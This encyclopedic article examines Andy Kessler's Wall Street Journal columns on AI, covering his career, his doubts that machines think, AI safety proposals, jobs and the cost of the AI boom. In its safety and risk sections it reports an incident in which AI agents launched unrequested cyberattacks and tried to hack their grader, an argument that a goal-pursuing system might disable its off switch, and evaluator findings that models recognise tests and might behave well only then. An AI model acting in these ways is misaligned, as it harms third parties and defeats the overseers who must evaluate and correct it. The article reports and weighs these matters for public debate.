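# Andy Kessler's Wall Street Journal Columns on AI Risk and Regulation

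## Who Andy Kessler is and the debate he entered

Andy Kessler is an American writer and former investor whose column, "Inside View", appears on the opinion page of The Wall Street Journal. He designed computer chips, then analysed chip companies for Wall Street, then ran a hedge fund through the internet boom of the late 1990s. He disagrees about artificial intelligence with many of the people who build it. He argues that AI is not turning into a thinking machine, that it will make life better despite wasted investment and lost jobs, and that the threat of lawsuits does more than regulation to make AI companies careful.

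He has made this case in the same years that prominent researchers asked AI companies to stop training their largest systems. In that period, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, and the head of its rival Anthropic asked the industry to slow down.

### From chip design to the opinion page

Kessler earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Cornell in 1980 and a master's from the University of Illinois in 1981, according to the author's note in his *How We Got Here* (2004), a history of computing and stock markets. He worked for about five years, until 1985, at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, where he designed modem chips and wrote chip-design software.

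He remembers the place as a giant bureaucracy. In Mixergy's interview *The Dotcom Visionary Who Got Out At The Top*, from about 2010, he said that each December a manager would discover that the department was about to lose the unspent part of its budget. Kessler could then spend $1.5 million in a day on minicomputers and terminals. AT&T was a regulated monopoly, so its customers covered the bill: "Grandma calling long distance would pay for my VAX 11780s." The story is about waste, not safety, but his case against AI regulation shows the same attitude.

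In 1985 the brokerage PaineWebber hired Kessler to follow electronics companies such as Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, although he did not know what a balance sheet was. The firm wanted an engineer who could judge the companies' claims about themselves because, as he told Mixergy, "they don't lie but they spin these great stories". In 1989 he moved to Morgan Stanley as its semiconductor analyst, where he also helped take young companies public.

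In those years he learned the economic idea he has relied on since. Each new memory chip sold for about $10, the same as the last one, but had four times the capacity. Demand for computing was elastic, meaning that when the price fell, buyers bought so much more that they spent more in total. If the price of a unit of memory halves and sales triple, the industry's revenue grows by half. Kessler came to treat falling prices as the test of any technology investment, and "Lower prices drive wealth" is the first of the five creeds he set out in *How We Got Here*. This idea is probably also the main source of his optimism about AI.

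In 1993 Kessler went to San Francisco to run a venture fund for the firm Unterberg Harris, and around 1996 he founded Velocity Capital Management with Fred Kittler, who had managed a billion-dollar portfolio at J.P. Morgan. They applied the lesson of the chips to communications, expecting each drop in the price of bandwidth to open up some new use for it. By Kessler's own account, the partners aimed to raise $100 million, started with $11 million, and eventually raised about $80 million, which grew to more than $1 billion. About half of the initial $11 million came from a Swiss billionaire he had met on a flight to New York. Promoters of his books often say instead that he turned $100 million into $1 billion.

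Late in 1999, with the fund up 380 percent for the year, investors from Bahrain and Saudi Arabia each tried to put in $500 million within the same two weeks. Kessler took this as a sign that investors were putting too much money into technology shares, and over the next year or so the partners returned their clients' money. He does not claim to have timed the market's peak. But the episode helps explain how he can believe, as he does about AI, both that investors in a boom are throwing money away and that the technology is real.

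Kessler drew a lesson about prediction from one of his best investments. He and Kittler bought a tenth of a small chip company at around $3 a share because they expected every household to own a machine for recording DVDs. Instead, people began burning downloaded music onto CDs, the company's chips went into nearly every new PC, and the partners sold at about $200 a share. "You don't have to get it exactly right," he concluded. That is sound advice for a portfolio, where one large gain can pay for several mistakes, but it applies less well to a catastrophe that could happen only once.

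Kessler's first book, *Wall Street Meat* (2003), is a memoir of his years as an analyst, and his second, *Running Money* (2004), is about the hedge fund. Penguin Random House's *Andy Kessler* lists several more, including *The End of Medicine* and *Eat People*. In *Eat People*, according to WNYC's *Andy Kessler* (February 2011), he argues that entrepreneurs who eliminate jobs in the short term help workers in the long term. He was enthusiastic about talking personal assistants long before ChatGPT. His novel *Grumby* (2010) is about one that recognises faces and answers questions aloud, and he told Mixergy that such a device was ten years away.

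Andy Kessler writes "Inside View", a Wall Street Journal column that covers technology and markets "and where they intersect with culture", according to the newspaper's page about him, *Andy Kessler*. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared, the column won the Gerald Loeb Award for commentary, a business journalism prize from the UCLA Anderson School of Management.

### Language models, AGI and existential risk

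ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are both built on large language models, which are AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an automatic procedure compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts billions of internal numbers to make later predictions slightly more accurate. Further training enables the model to answer questions and follow instructions. Companies now also run these models as agents, programs that work through long tasks step by step, using other software, with little human direction.

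Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can. In a column that National Review's *AI* quotes at length, Kessler calls AGI "the promised land" of AI enthusiasts and tells readers not to fall for it.

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The term excludes most of the harm that people blame on AI, such as bad medical answers and lost jobs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described some of the larger dangers in a 19,000-word essay in January 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* highlighted three of his examples: AI seizing power, autocratic governments using it for repression, and individuals using it to make biological weapons. Only the first requires a machine that acts against its makers.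 The other two require a capable tool and people with bad intentions, so they would remain dangers even if machines cannot think.

### The pause letter and the licensing agency, 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The signatories asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the halt to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the labs would not agree to it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

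The signers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI; Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Elon Musk. The number of signatures later passed 30,000.

The letter also proposed that labs and outside experts use the six months to write shared safety rules, and that independent auditors check that developers kept to them. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and legal liability for harm that AI causes. Kessler offers liability as a replacement for such rules, while the signatories wanted both. They pointed out that society had paused other dangerous technologies, and ended with an appeal: "Let's enjoy a long AI summer, not rush unprepared into a fall."

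No leading lab stopped, and no government ordered one to. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave a reason for thinking the idea premature. He recalled that the question in 2023 was always what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, so studying their dangers was, he wrote, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This only partly answers the letter, because auditors and regulators take time to set up, and that work did not require more capable models.

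Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a different proposal to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023. Wheeler (2023), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, quoted him as calling for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency would enforce safety standards and could revoke licences. Altman also suggested outside audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control. The letter called for every developer above the GPT-4 line to pause temporarily, whereas Altman's proposal would have let companies that met the standards continue, provided they had permission for as long as they stayed in the business.

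Wheeler called this a mounting "drum beat" of AI executives asking the government to regulate them. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a legislative framework that September, but Congress did not pass it. Altman's enthusiasm also faded. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him in May 2025 how harmful a system of prior government approval would be, he said it would be disastrous.

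### The call for a slowdown, 2026

The third proposal came amid far greater alarm. In early September 2026 an Anthropic employee resigned over AI safety, and within days, on 12 September, Amodei published his essay, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. In *Oppenheimer, Inc*, Galloway (2026) marvelled that a 27-year-old could set off a "global panic" by leaving a company after four months. His larger complaint was that a few firms were collecting the profits of AI while the public bore the risk.

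Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. A swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task, and had tried to break into the system that was grading their performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.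 This was a forecast about systems that did not yet exist. He also reported milder misbehaviour that had already occurred at other AI companies, including the one he heads.

His plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the ongoing access an employee has, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step, whatever its competitors did.

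Newspapers called this a slowdown. Companies would keep training models but take longer to make them safe, whereas the 2023 letter called for a pause. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend).

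By the Monday, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the call was gaining support among leaders of the largest AI companies. Altman and Musk both responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

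Some of the plan has since gone ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the rest of the industry. The White House had also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but falls far short of an agreement about speed. Limits on the pace of development were still only a proposal. Amodei included them in an outline for a law, along with compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also repeated that stopping AI development outright would be "both infeasible and undesirable".

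Fifteen days after the September essay appeared, Kessler answered it by name in *The Real AI Fear* (2026). He listed it as part of the "recent hubbub" about escaping agents and human extinction, and advised readers to ignore the noise and ask who would be liable.

### His columns on AI

Kessler's columns on AI include:

- **July 2023 or later:** a column on whether AI can become a "thinking machine", which National Review quotes at length.
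- **August 2026:** "Does AI Have a Fiduciary Duty?", on whether AI companies owe their users the loyalty and care that a lawyer owes a client; he quotes it in his September column.
- **27 September 2026:** "The Real AI Fear: Lawyers", on liability as a better safeguard than regulation, which the website Free Republic excerpts under Kessler's name.

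## Why he says AI will not become a thinking machine

Kessler argued in two columns that AI will not become a thinking machine. One probably dates from around the end of 2023, since National Review quotes it beside an essay about that year's events. In it he argued that computers win at games because games have rules, and that life has none. In the other, "AI Can't Teach AI New Tricks", from October 2024, he argued that large language models were running into technical limits. The 2024 column is better reasoned, but two years of results have gone against most of its testable claims.

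### Games, rules and 35,000 decisions

Kessler starts with the test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot tell which is which. Kessler expected the "digirati" to announce soon that some system had passed, and to conclude that superintelligent, sentient computers had arrived. In his view, passing would show only that a machine can fool people. "I'm with Turing," he wrote, referring to Turing's remark that the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss.

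Turing's views fit poorly with Kessler's argument. In his next sentence, which The New York Review of Books quotes, Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would "be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". In the same paper, as The New Atlantis recounts, he answered nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), a study of his predictions, treats the imitation game as partly a half-serious reply to critics and partly propaganda for building machines that learn. Turing wanted to replace the vague question of whether machines can think with a better one, but he did not say that they can't. Kessler also reversed Turing's forecast. He wrote that Turing expected machines to imitate humans successfully 70 percent of the time by 2000. Turing expected questioners to be right no more than 70 percent of the time,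 so the machine would succeed about 30 percent of the time.

The mistake does not affect Kessler's main argument, which is about games. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by calculating several hundred million moves a second, and computers have since won at Go and on the quiz show "Jeopardy!". Kessler calls these "finite systems". He says computing power wins "in worlds of defined rules", whereas people have free will and almost infinite choices. He cites a University of Leicester researcher's estimate that a person makes more than 35,000 conscious decisions a day. He concludes that to emulate that person, a computer would need to compute more than 10^100,000 moves (a 1 followed by 100,000 zeros), or "roughly 35,000 factorial".

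The factorial of 35,000 (35,000 × 34,999 × 34,998 and so on down to 1) is about 10^143,800. That is more than Kessler's 10^100,000, but a factorial counts the possible orders of 35,000 different things, and a person's day is not a reordering of a fixed list of decisions. The number of possible days is the number of options at each decision, multiplied together. With 35,000 yes-or-no choices, that is 2^35,000, or about 10^10,500. Each decision would need about 720 options to reach 10^100,000. The estimate of 35,000 decisions is also hard to believe, since it implies a conscious decision every 1.6 seconds of a 16-hour day.

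A more careful count would not fix the argument, because the number of possible days is a poor measure of the computation needed to get through one. Someone who makes 35,000 decisions one at a time, with ten options each, compares 350,000 options, even though there are 10^35,000 possible combinations. Planning ahead takes more computation than deciding one step at a time, but people plan too, and no human brain could do so if it required listing every possible future.

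Kessler mentions Google's victory at Go as an example of what brute computing power can do in a finite world, but it is better evidence that a machine can choose well without working through every possibility. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, examined a tiny fraction of those positions. One neural network suggested promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and the program searched only the lines of play that looked worthwhile.

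A stronger form of the point about rules concerns learning and does not depend on huge numbers. According to Mind Matters (2021), a website sceptical of claims about machine intelligence, the writer George Gilder describes game-playing programs as training by guessing, measuring the error, adjusting the answer and repeating. The error is easy to measure in chess, where a loss counts as minus one, a draw as zero and a win as plus one. An economy has no agreed winning position, so a program has no target to adjust towards.

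Large language models avoid part of this difficulty. Their training turns written language into a game with a score, because each prediction can be checked immediately against the real text. Kessler partly accepts this. He rejects the view that ChatGPT is mere "autocompletion" or a "stochastic parrot", a machine that strings words together by probability without understanding them. He thinks its intelligence comes from "the human logic embedded between words and sentences", which is enough "to emulate rudimentary reasoning". But the score rewards a model for sounding like the text, which does not ensure that what it says is correct.

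Kessler also appeals to consciousness, writing that readers should not fall for AGI and that their "inner voice and self-awareness explain why". But claims about AGI concern the work a machine can do, and a machine might do that work without an inner voice. Kessler rightly asks for "solid definitions of thinking, intelligence and sentience". Without them, his own answer ("But thinking? Nah") could mean that machines have no experiences, that they reason badly, or both.

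*We Now Know How AI "Thinks"*, by Kessler's Journal colleague Mims, offers evidence for the claim about reasoning. It reports research suggesting that models learn an enormous number of rules of thumb and apply them selectively to whatever they encounter. Mims considers this a basic limit of the design. He may be right, but knowing how a system reaches its answers does not tell us how good those answers can get.

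### Babies and kiwis

By October 2024 Kessler was making more technical arguments. MishTalk's *Is AI Smarter than a 1-Year-Old?*, a post on an investment blog, quotes most of his column "AI Can't Teach AI New Tricks". Kessler made fun of "breathless press releases", including a prediction by Amodei that "powerful AI" would surpass human intelligence in many areas by 2026. He countered with a set of "paradoxes", one about spending on the AI boom and the others about the technology. He concluded more mildly that AI will improve our lives, "but it isn't a straight line up".

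MishTalk agreed with the column, as National Review had with the earlier one. The best objection in the comments under the MishTalk post was that a limit on networks trained to copy patterns need not apply to other designs. Catholic365's *Honoring Saint Matthew* replies to Kessler by name, but it is about schools and a different column, "Is AI Making Us Dumb?". The researchers whose work bears on the technical limits were answering the general arguments rather than Kessler.

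Kessler begins with Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The usual explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while humans have had very little time to evolve an ability for algebra. Kessler accepts this explanation, writing that most innate skills "are built into our DNA", and sums up by saying that babies are smarter than AI.

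Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that the paradox is neither true nor useful. He thinks it reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on and can't predict what will turn out easy or hard. Nobody writes papers about tasks that are trivial for both people and machines, and few researchers attempt tasks that neither can do. That leaves the tasks where people and machines differ, which will look like a paradox whatever the overall pattern is. Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation and thinks the paradox has given people false comfort about robotics.

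He shares some of Kessler's scepticism about machine intelligence but rejects this argument for it. The Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) quotes him as saying that much of his writing rests on the idea "that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth". Machines have also improved at perception and movement, and Waymo's driverless cars now carry passengers through city traffic. Even if robots stayed clumsy for decades, the paradox would be little evidence against AGI, which concerns intellectual work, such as writing software, that does not require physical skill.

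Kessler supported the point with a study released the week before by Apple researchers, who concluded that language models copy the reasoning steps in their training data and cannot do "genuine logical reasoning". The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes what appears to be the same work. The researchers took simple word problems from a well-known mathematics test and added details that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, since small kiwis still count. All the models did substantially worse with the irrelevant details. This was good evidence that the models of 2024 relied on familiar patterns, and a child who understood the question would have made such errors far less often.

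### Running out of words

Kessler also argues that AI is limited by the supply of text. If AI gets its intelligence from human writing, it needs more human writing to improve, and he reports that some researchers expected the supply to run out between 2026 and 2032. Models were training on about 30 trillion words. He asked whether they would need 30 quadrillion, a thousand times as many, within a decade to be "Moore's Law-like".

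Kessler should have caught the mistake in the thousandfold figure. Moore's Law, the chip industry's rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, gives a factor of 32 in a decade, while a thousandfold increase requires doubling every year. His worry still holds with the correct factor. *Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, gave the same range of dates and estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Thirty-two times 30 trillion is 960 trillion, about three times that supply.

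AI can produce unlimited text, but Kessler says that training on it leads to model collapse, in which "output becomes gibberish". Shumailov and colleagues had shown this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text generated by the previous one. Each model slightly under-represents rare words and facts, so the next model's training data contains fewer of them, and small errors build up. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

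The collapse depends on discarding the human text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data, the damage was minor. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) tests whether it matters if each generation's synthetic data replaces the old data or is added to it. The paper proves that, in a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulates, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its value in the first generation. The paper's experiments with language models followed the same pattern. Since companies do not delete their human text when they add synthetic text, the claim that "you can't train AI models on AI-generated prose" is too strong. But these results do not show that training on its own output makes a model any smarter.

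Reinforcement learning lets a model get smarter from its own work. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the training procedure makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely next time. The model writes all the text, but the checker adds new information about which attempts succeeded. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method, without showing the model any human solutions at that stage, and raised the model's score on a hard American high-school mathematics contest from 15.6 to 71 percent. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning for o1, which it released a month before Kessler's column. Kessler quotes the company's claim that its latest models spend "more time thinking before they respond", and asks, "Thinking? Reasoning?" But the method used to train the model he was mocking answers his worry about text.

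Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* dates a speed-up in progress to the months when developers adopted this kind of training, gave models more computing time per answer, and had them write out their reasoning. These changes came together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Three of the four measures showed the acceleration. The fourth, WeirdML, is a set of programming problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. It may not have shown the acceleration because developers had not trained models for anything like it. This fits the stronger version of Kessler's point about rules, that AI has improved fastest where a program can score the answers.

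### Diminishing returns and the wall

The last technical limit Kessler raises is scale. He quotes a Google researcher who expected bigger models to bring large gains "but with diminishing returns", and adds that language models "could hit a wall".

The measure behind this claim is loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can always guess the next word, and researchers call the rest reducible. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that loss falls as a power law as developers add computing power, data and model size, a result that CoRecursive, a programming podcast, uses to explain why spending on more chips worked so well. A simple version of the law is:

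reducible loss = A × C^(−0.05)

Here C is the computing power used in training and A is a constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, cutting it by about 11 percent. The next tenfold increase cuts what is left by another 11 percent. A thousandfold increase cuts the reducible loss by about 29 percent, and halving it takes about a million times the original computing power.

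Kessler was right about diminishing returns, but a power law has no point at which improvement stops. Each tenfold increase in computing reduces the loss by the same proportion as the last, so the question is whether anyone can afford the next one. Kessler had built his career on the observation that computing keeps getting cheaper. The law also assumes that the training method stays the same, and a better method can produce a lower loss from the same chips.

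AI kept improving at a steady pace after early 2025, though for a while it seemed plausible that progress had hit a wall. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many people who had expected another leap, and developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, the best model scored about 145 in March 2025, 150 that August and 159 in March 2026, a gain of roughly 1.25 points a month throughout.

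AI's results in mathematics are even harder to reconcile with his column. In 2026, OpenAI's models solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The problem carries a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had been unable to solve it since the 1930s. Mukunda (2026) notes in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that the models took 88 hours, just three years after OpenAI had described its models as good at grade-school mathematics. The training data contained no solution to the problem for them to copy. Even if they recombined steps from older proofs, human mathematicians do that too. The Amodei prediction that Kessler mocked came true on time, at least in mathematics.

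Mukunda, who wrote the Bloomberg column, accepts the achievement but still argues that returns will diminish, because the more one knows, the harder it becomes to learn more. This objection is more durable than Kessler's because it rests on the difficulty of discovery rather than a shortage of text. But it concerns how fast AI will advance, and does not show that AI cannot reason.

### Whether a machine has to think to be dangerous

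A machine does not need to think to be dangerous, so regulators could not relax even if Kessler were right that machines do not think. National Review implied that they could when it introduced his earlier column as an answer to a belief that had "quickened the pulses of regulators everywhere". Notre Dame Magazine's *Too Smart for Our Own Good?* quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking: "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." Deep Blue beat Kasparov without an inner voice, and a program that breaks into computers does the same damage whether or not it has any experience of doing so. Kessler himself writes that AI "will outpace humans in many areas", and how safe it is depends on which areas those are.

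Notre Dame Magazine explains why a machine without a self, and so without a wish to survive, might still resist being turned off. A system cannot reach its goal once somebody has shut it down, so a sufficiently capable one might disable the switch. This requires a goal and the ability to plan, but no self-awareness. Someone on Kessler's side therefore could not safely assume that people can always turn off a machine that has no self. The real disagreement is over how persistently AI systems pursue goals. A chatbot that answers one question at a time hardly pursues them at all. An agent that works on a task for hours does so more persistently, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to break into the system that was grading them.

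The technical limits Kessler describes matter more to the question of AI risk than his doubts about consciousness. If progress had stopped in 2024 because developers ran out of training text, models would probably have stayed too weak to do the things Amodei now worries about.

Evaluators already have to deal with AI abilities that look like thinking, whatever they are called. In a November 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that can recognise a test of its behaviour might behave well only during such tests, which is a problem for evaluators whether or not the model is conscious.

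## Jobs, productivity and the cost of the AI boom

A machine does not have to think to replace a worker, and Kessler was praising technology that replaces workers long before ChatGPT. Whether his optimism about lost jobs and wasted investment is justified depends a lot on how long the losses last and who bears them.

### Creators and servers

The title of *Eat People* (2011) refers to eliminating jobs. In *The Key to Your Company's Survival?*, a guest post for CBS News about the book, Kessler wrote that wealth comes only from productivity, which he defined as output per worker hour. An economy can also grow by adding people, he wrote, but nobody gets richer if they just do each other's laundry. He argued that entrepreneurs raise productivity by "wasting" whatever has become abundant. For example, cash machines waste transistors to replace bank tellers, and Google wastes hard drives to replace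 librarians.

Kessler's best example is electricity. A better steam turbine made it cheap in 1903, and four years later James Spangler, a janitor with asthma, invented an electric vacuum cleaner. Sweepers lost their jobs while vacuum manufacturers were hiring. Middle-class families got machines that do the work of cooks and cleaners they could never have afforded to hire.

In "Is Your Job an Endangered Species?", a February 2011 Wall Street Journal article quoted in beSpacific's *WSJ*, Kessler divided workers into creators and servers. Creators "are the ones driving productivity" by writing code, designing chips or inventing drugs. Servers build homes, provide food and give legal advice to creators and to one another. Kessler predicted that machines would replace many servers.

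The law protects some servers. *Lawyers as sponges and thieves* (Ribstein, 2011) explained two of Kessler's categories. "Sponges" got their jobs by passing a test meant to limit supply, and "thieves" depend on a government mandate. Lawyers fit both categories. Ribstein, a law professor, mostly agreed with Kessler but asked how technology alone could remove an advantage that the law gives. He answered that companies selling legal software would lobby against the restrictions.

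Kessler's timing was poor. He called bank tellers "nearly extinct" when American banks still employed about half a million of them. He also told readers to "watch enrollment dwindle in law schools and medical schools". First-year law school enrollment fell by nearly a third over the next five years, during a bad job market for graduates, but medical school enrollment grew.

AI is a bigger problem for the scheme because writing code, Kessler's first example of a creator's work, is one of the things AI does best. He was not alone in thinking such work was safe. In AVC's *Jobs* (2013), a blog post that quotes Kessler, a venture capitalist doubted that new industries would hire unskilled workers at the old rate but expected strong demand for software engineers, designers, writers and analysts for the foreseeable future.

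Kessler later applied "doing more with less" to AI in a March 2026 podcast interview. The episode description for *Going Big with Andy Kessler* (Going Big! with Kevin Gentry, 2026) lists coding first among the careers that AI tools are about to reshape, before customer service, medicine and law. It summarises his career advice as staying curious and learning how to learn. That may be good advice, but it is much vaguer than telling people to become creators.

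### What happens in the interlude

The argument of *Eat People* has a gap. Suppose ten bakers make 1,000 loaves an hour, and then a machine lets five of them make the same number. Output per worker has doubled, but the town has no more bread than before. It becomes richer only when the other five bakers produce something else. Kessler's claim that "more workers actually means lower productivity" is true only if output stays the same.

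In *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don't Bet on It Now*, Kessler's Journal colleague Ip (2026) described how the other five usually find work. Ip wrote that new technology creates new businesses and makes some of the remaining workers more productive and better paid. It also makes some goods cheaper, which leaves customers with money to spend on other things and so creates jobs elsewhere.

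National Review's writer, who answered Kessler by name and shared his doubts about thinking machines, did not deny that this might happen eventually. But he asked "what happens in the interlude", especially if many of the newly jobless had highly skilled, high-status jobs that no longer exist. He expected AI to reach much further up the job hierarchy than most earlier technology had.

Such interludes can be long. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 percent. Wages caught up later, so Kessler would be right about the long run, but many of the people who lost their trades died before then.

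### The evidence on jobs so far

The best evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from data on young workers. Stanford researchers used records from the payroll company ADP to compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Faster, Please!'s *Brace yourself the AI revolution* reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed fields such as accounting, customer service and software development had dropped 13 percent since 2022. Exposure made little difference among older workers, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*.

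Harvard researchers found something similar in LinkedIn data on 62 million American workers. According to Faster, Please!, junior employment fell sharply from early 2023 at firms that had created "AI integrator" roles, while senior employment there kept growing. The decline came from reduced hiring, not layoffs. These results suggest that people trying to enter a profession suffer first, whereas National Review's writer worried about established professionals. The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the decline, because firms that adopt AI early may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring.

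Other data suggest the opposite. Brookings describes work by Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), who used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households, and found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI. The broad result held under several measures of exposure. But the survey is much smaller than the ADP records and too small to divide narrow age groups by exposure, so it could easily miss job losses among 22-year-olds in a few occupations.

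Iscenko and Millet (2026), also in the Brookings review, found that job postings had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the decline began in 2022. ChatGPT was released only at the end of that November. The Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since March, which is at least as good an explanation for the start of the decline.

There was still no sign of mass unemployment from AI in 2026. Ip reported that the number of software developers, whom many people expected AI to replace first, was up 5 percent in January. Smith (2026) wrote in September, in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, that his acquaintances in San Francisco's technology industry take job displacement as a given.

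*What Happened To The So-Called AI Job Apocalypse?* (Bertolami, 2026) covers a longer period, two decades in which disrupted sectors lost nearly 20 million American jobs while total payrolls grew by 25.7 million. Bertolami called this roughly 1.3 new jobs for each one lost, a mistake that understates the support for Kessler's view. Payroll growth is already net of losses, so employers must have created about 45.7 million jobs, or 2.3 for each one lost.

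Bertolami's article is more useful on the speed of disruption, which he measures by half-life, the time an occupation takes to lose half its peak employment. Retirement can account for much of the decline if that takes thirty years, but if it takes three, people in mid-career have to find other work all at once, and many of the new jobs may be worse. Warehousing, one of his examples of growth, would probably be a step down for a lawyer who had been laid off.

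The Remote Labor Index is a reason to worry about how fast AI is improving. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), about twice the score of its own Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

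The 41.3 percent score is for freelance projects and does not mean that AI can do 41.3 percent of jobs. These projects come with a written brief and end with a finished product, whereas employees also have to work out what the client wants and deal with whatever goes wrong later. The client also needs someone to spot the failures, which are still the majority. But the employment studies mostly cover years when agents could do hardly any of this work. Kessler's optimism fits the job figures so far, but National Review's question is harder to dismiss now than when its writer asked it.

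### The $600 billion question

In October 2024, Kessler's column "AI Can't Teach AI New Tricks" questioned the AI boom as an investment. Besides AI's technical limits, it described a "spending paradox" in which demand for chips was almost insatiable, yet AI companies earned very little compared with what the industry was spending. Kessler's main figure, which MishTalk quotes, came from David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, who thought the industry needed $600 billion in revenue to pay back its spending on infrastructure.

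Kessler gave the total without the calculation, which is short. Cahn started with about $150 billion, the annual rate at which he expected Nvidia to be selling data-centre chips by late 2024. Chips are only about half the cost of a data centre, and the rest goes on buildings, power and other equipment, so he doubled the figure to $300 billion. The companies that rent the computing power also need to make money. If they keep half their revenue as gross margin, they must sell $600 billion of AI services to cover $300 billion of computing:

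$150 billion × 2 × 2 = $600 billion

The $600 billion is the revenue needed to pay for one year's chips at that rate. Chips work for several years, so companies can earn it over time, and over five years it comes to $120 billion a year. But companies buy more chips every year. After five years of buying at the same rate, they would be paying for five sets at once, which brings the requirement back to $600 billion a year. Both doublings are rough estimates. A company that accepts a thinner margin needs less revenue, and Google or Meta can earn back some of the cost through better advertising, which nobody counts as AI revenue.

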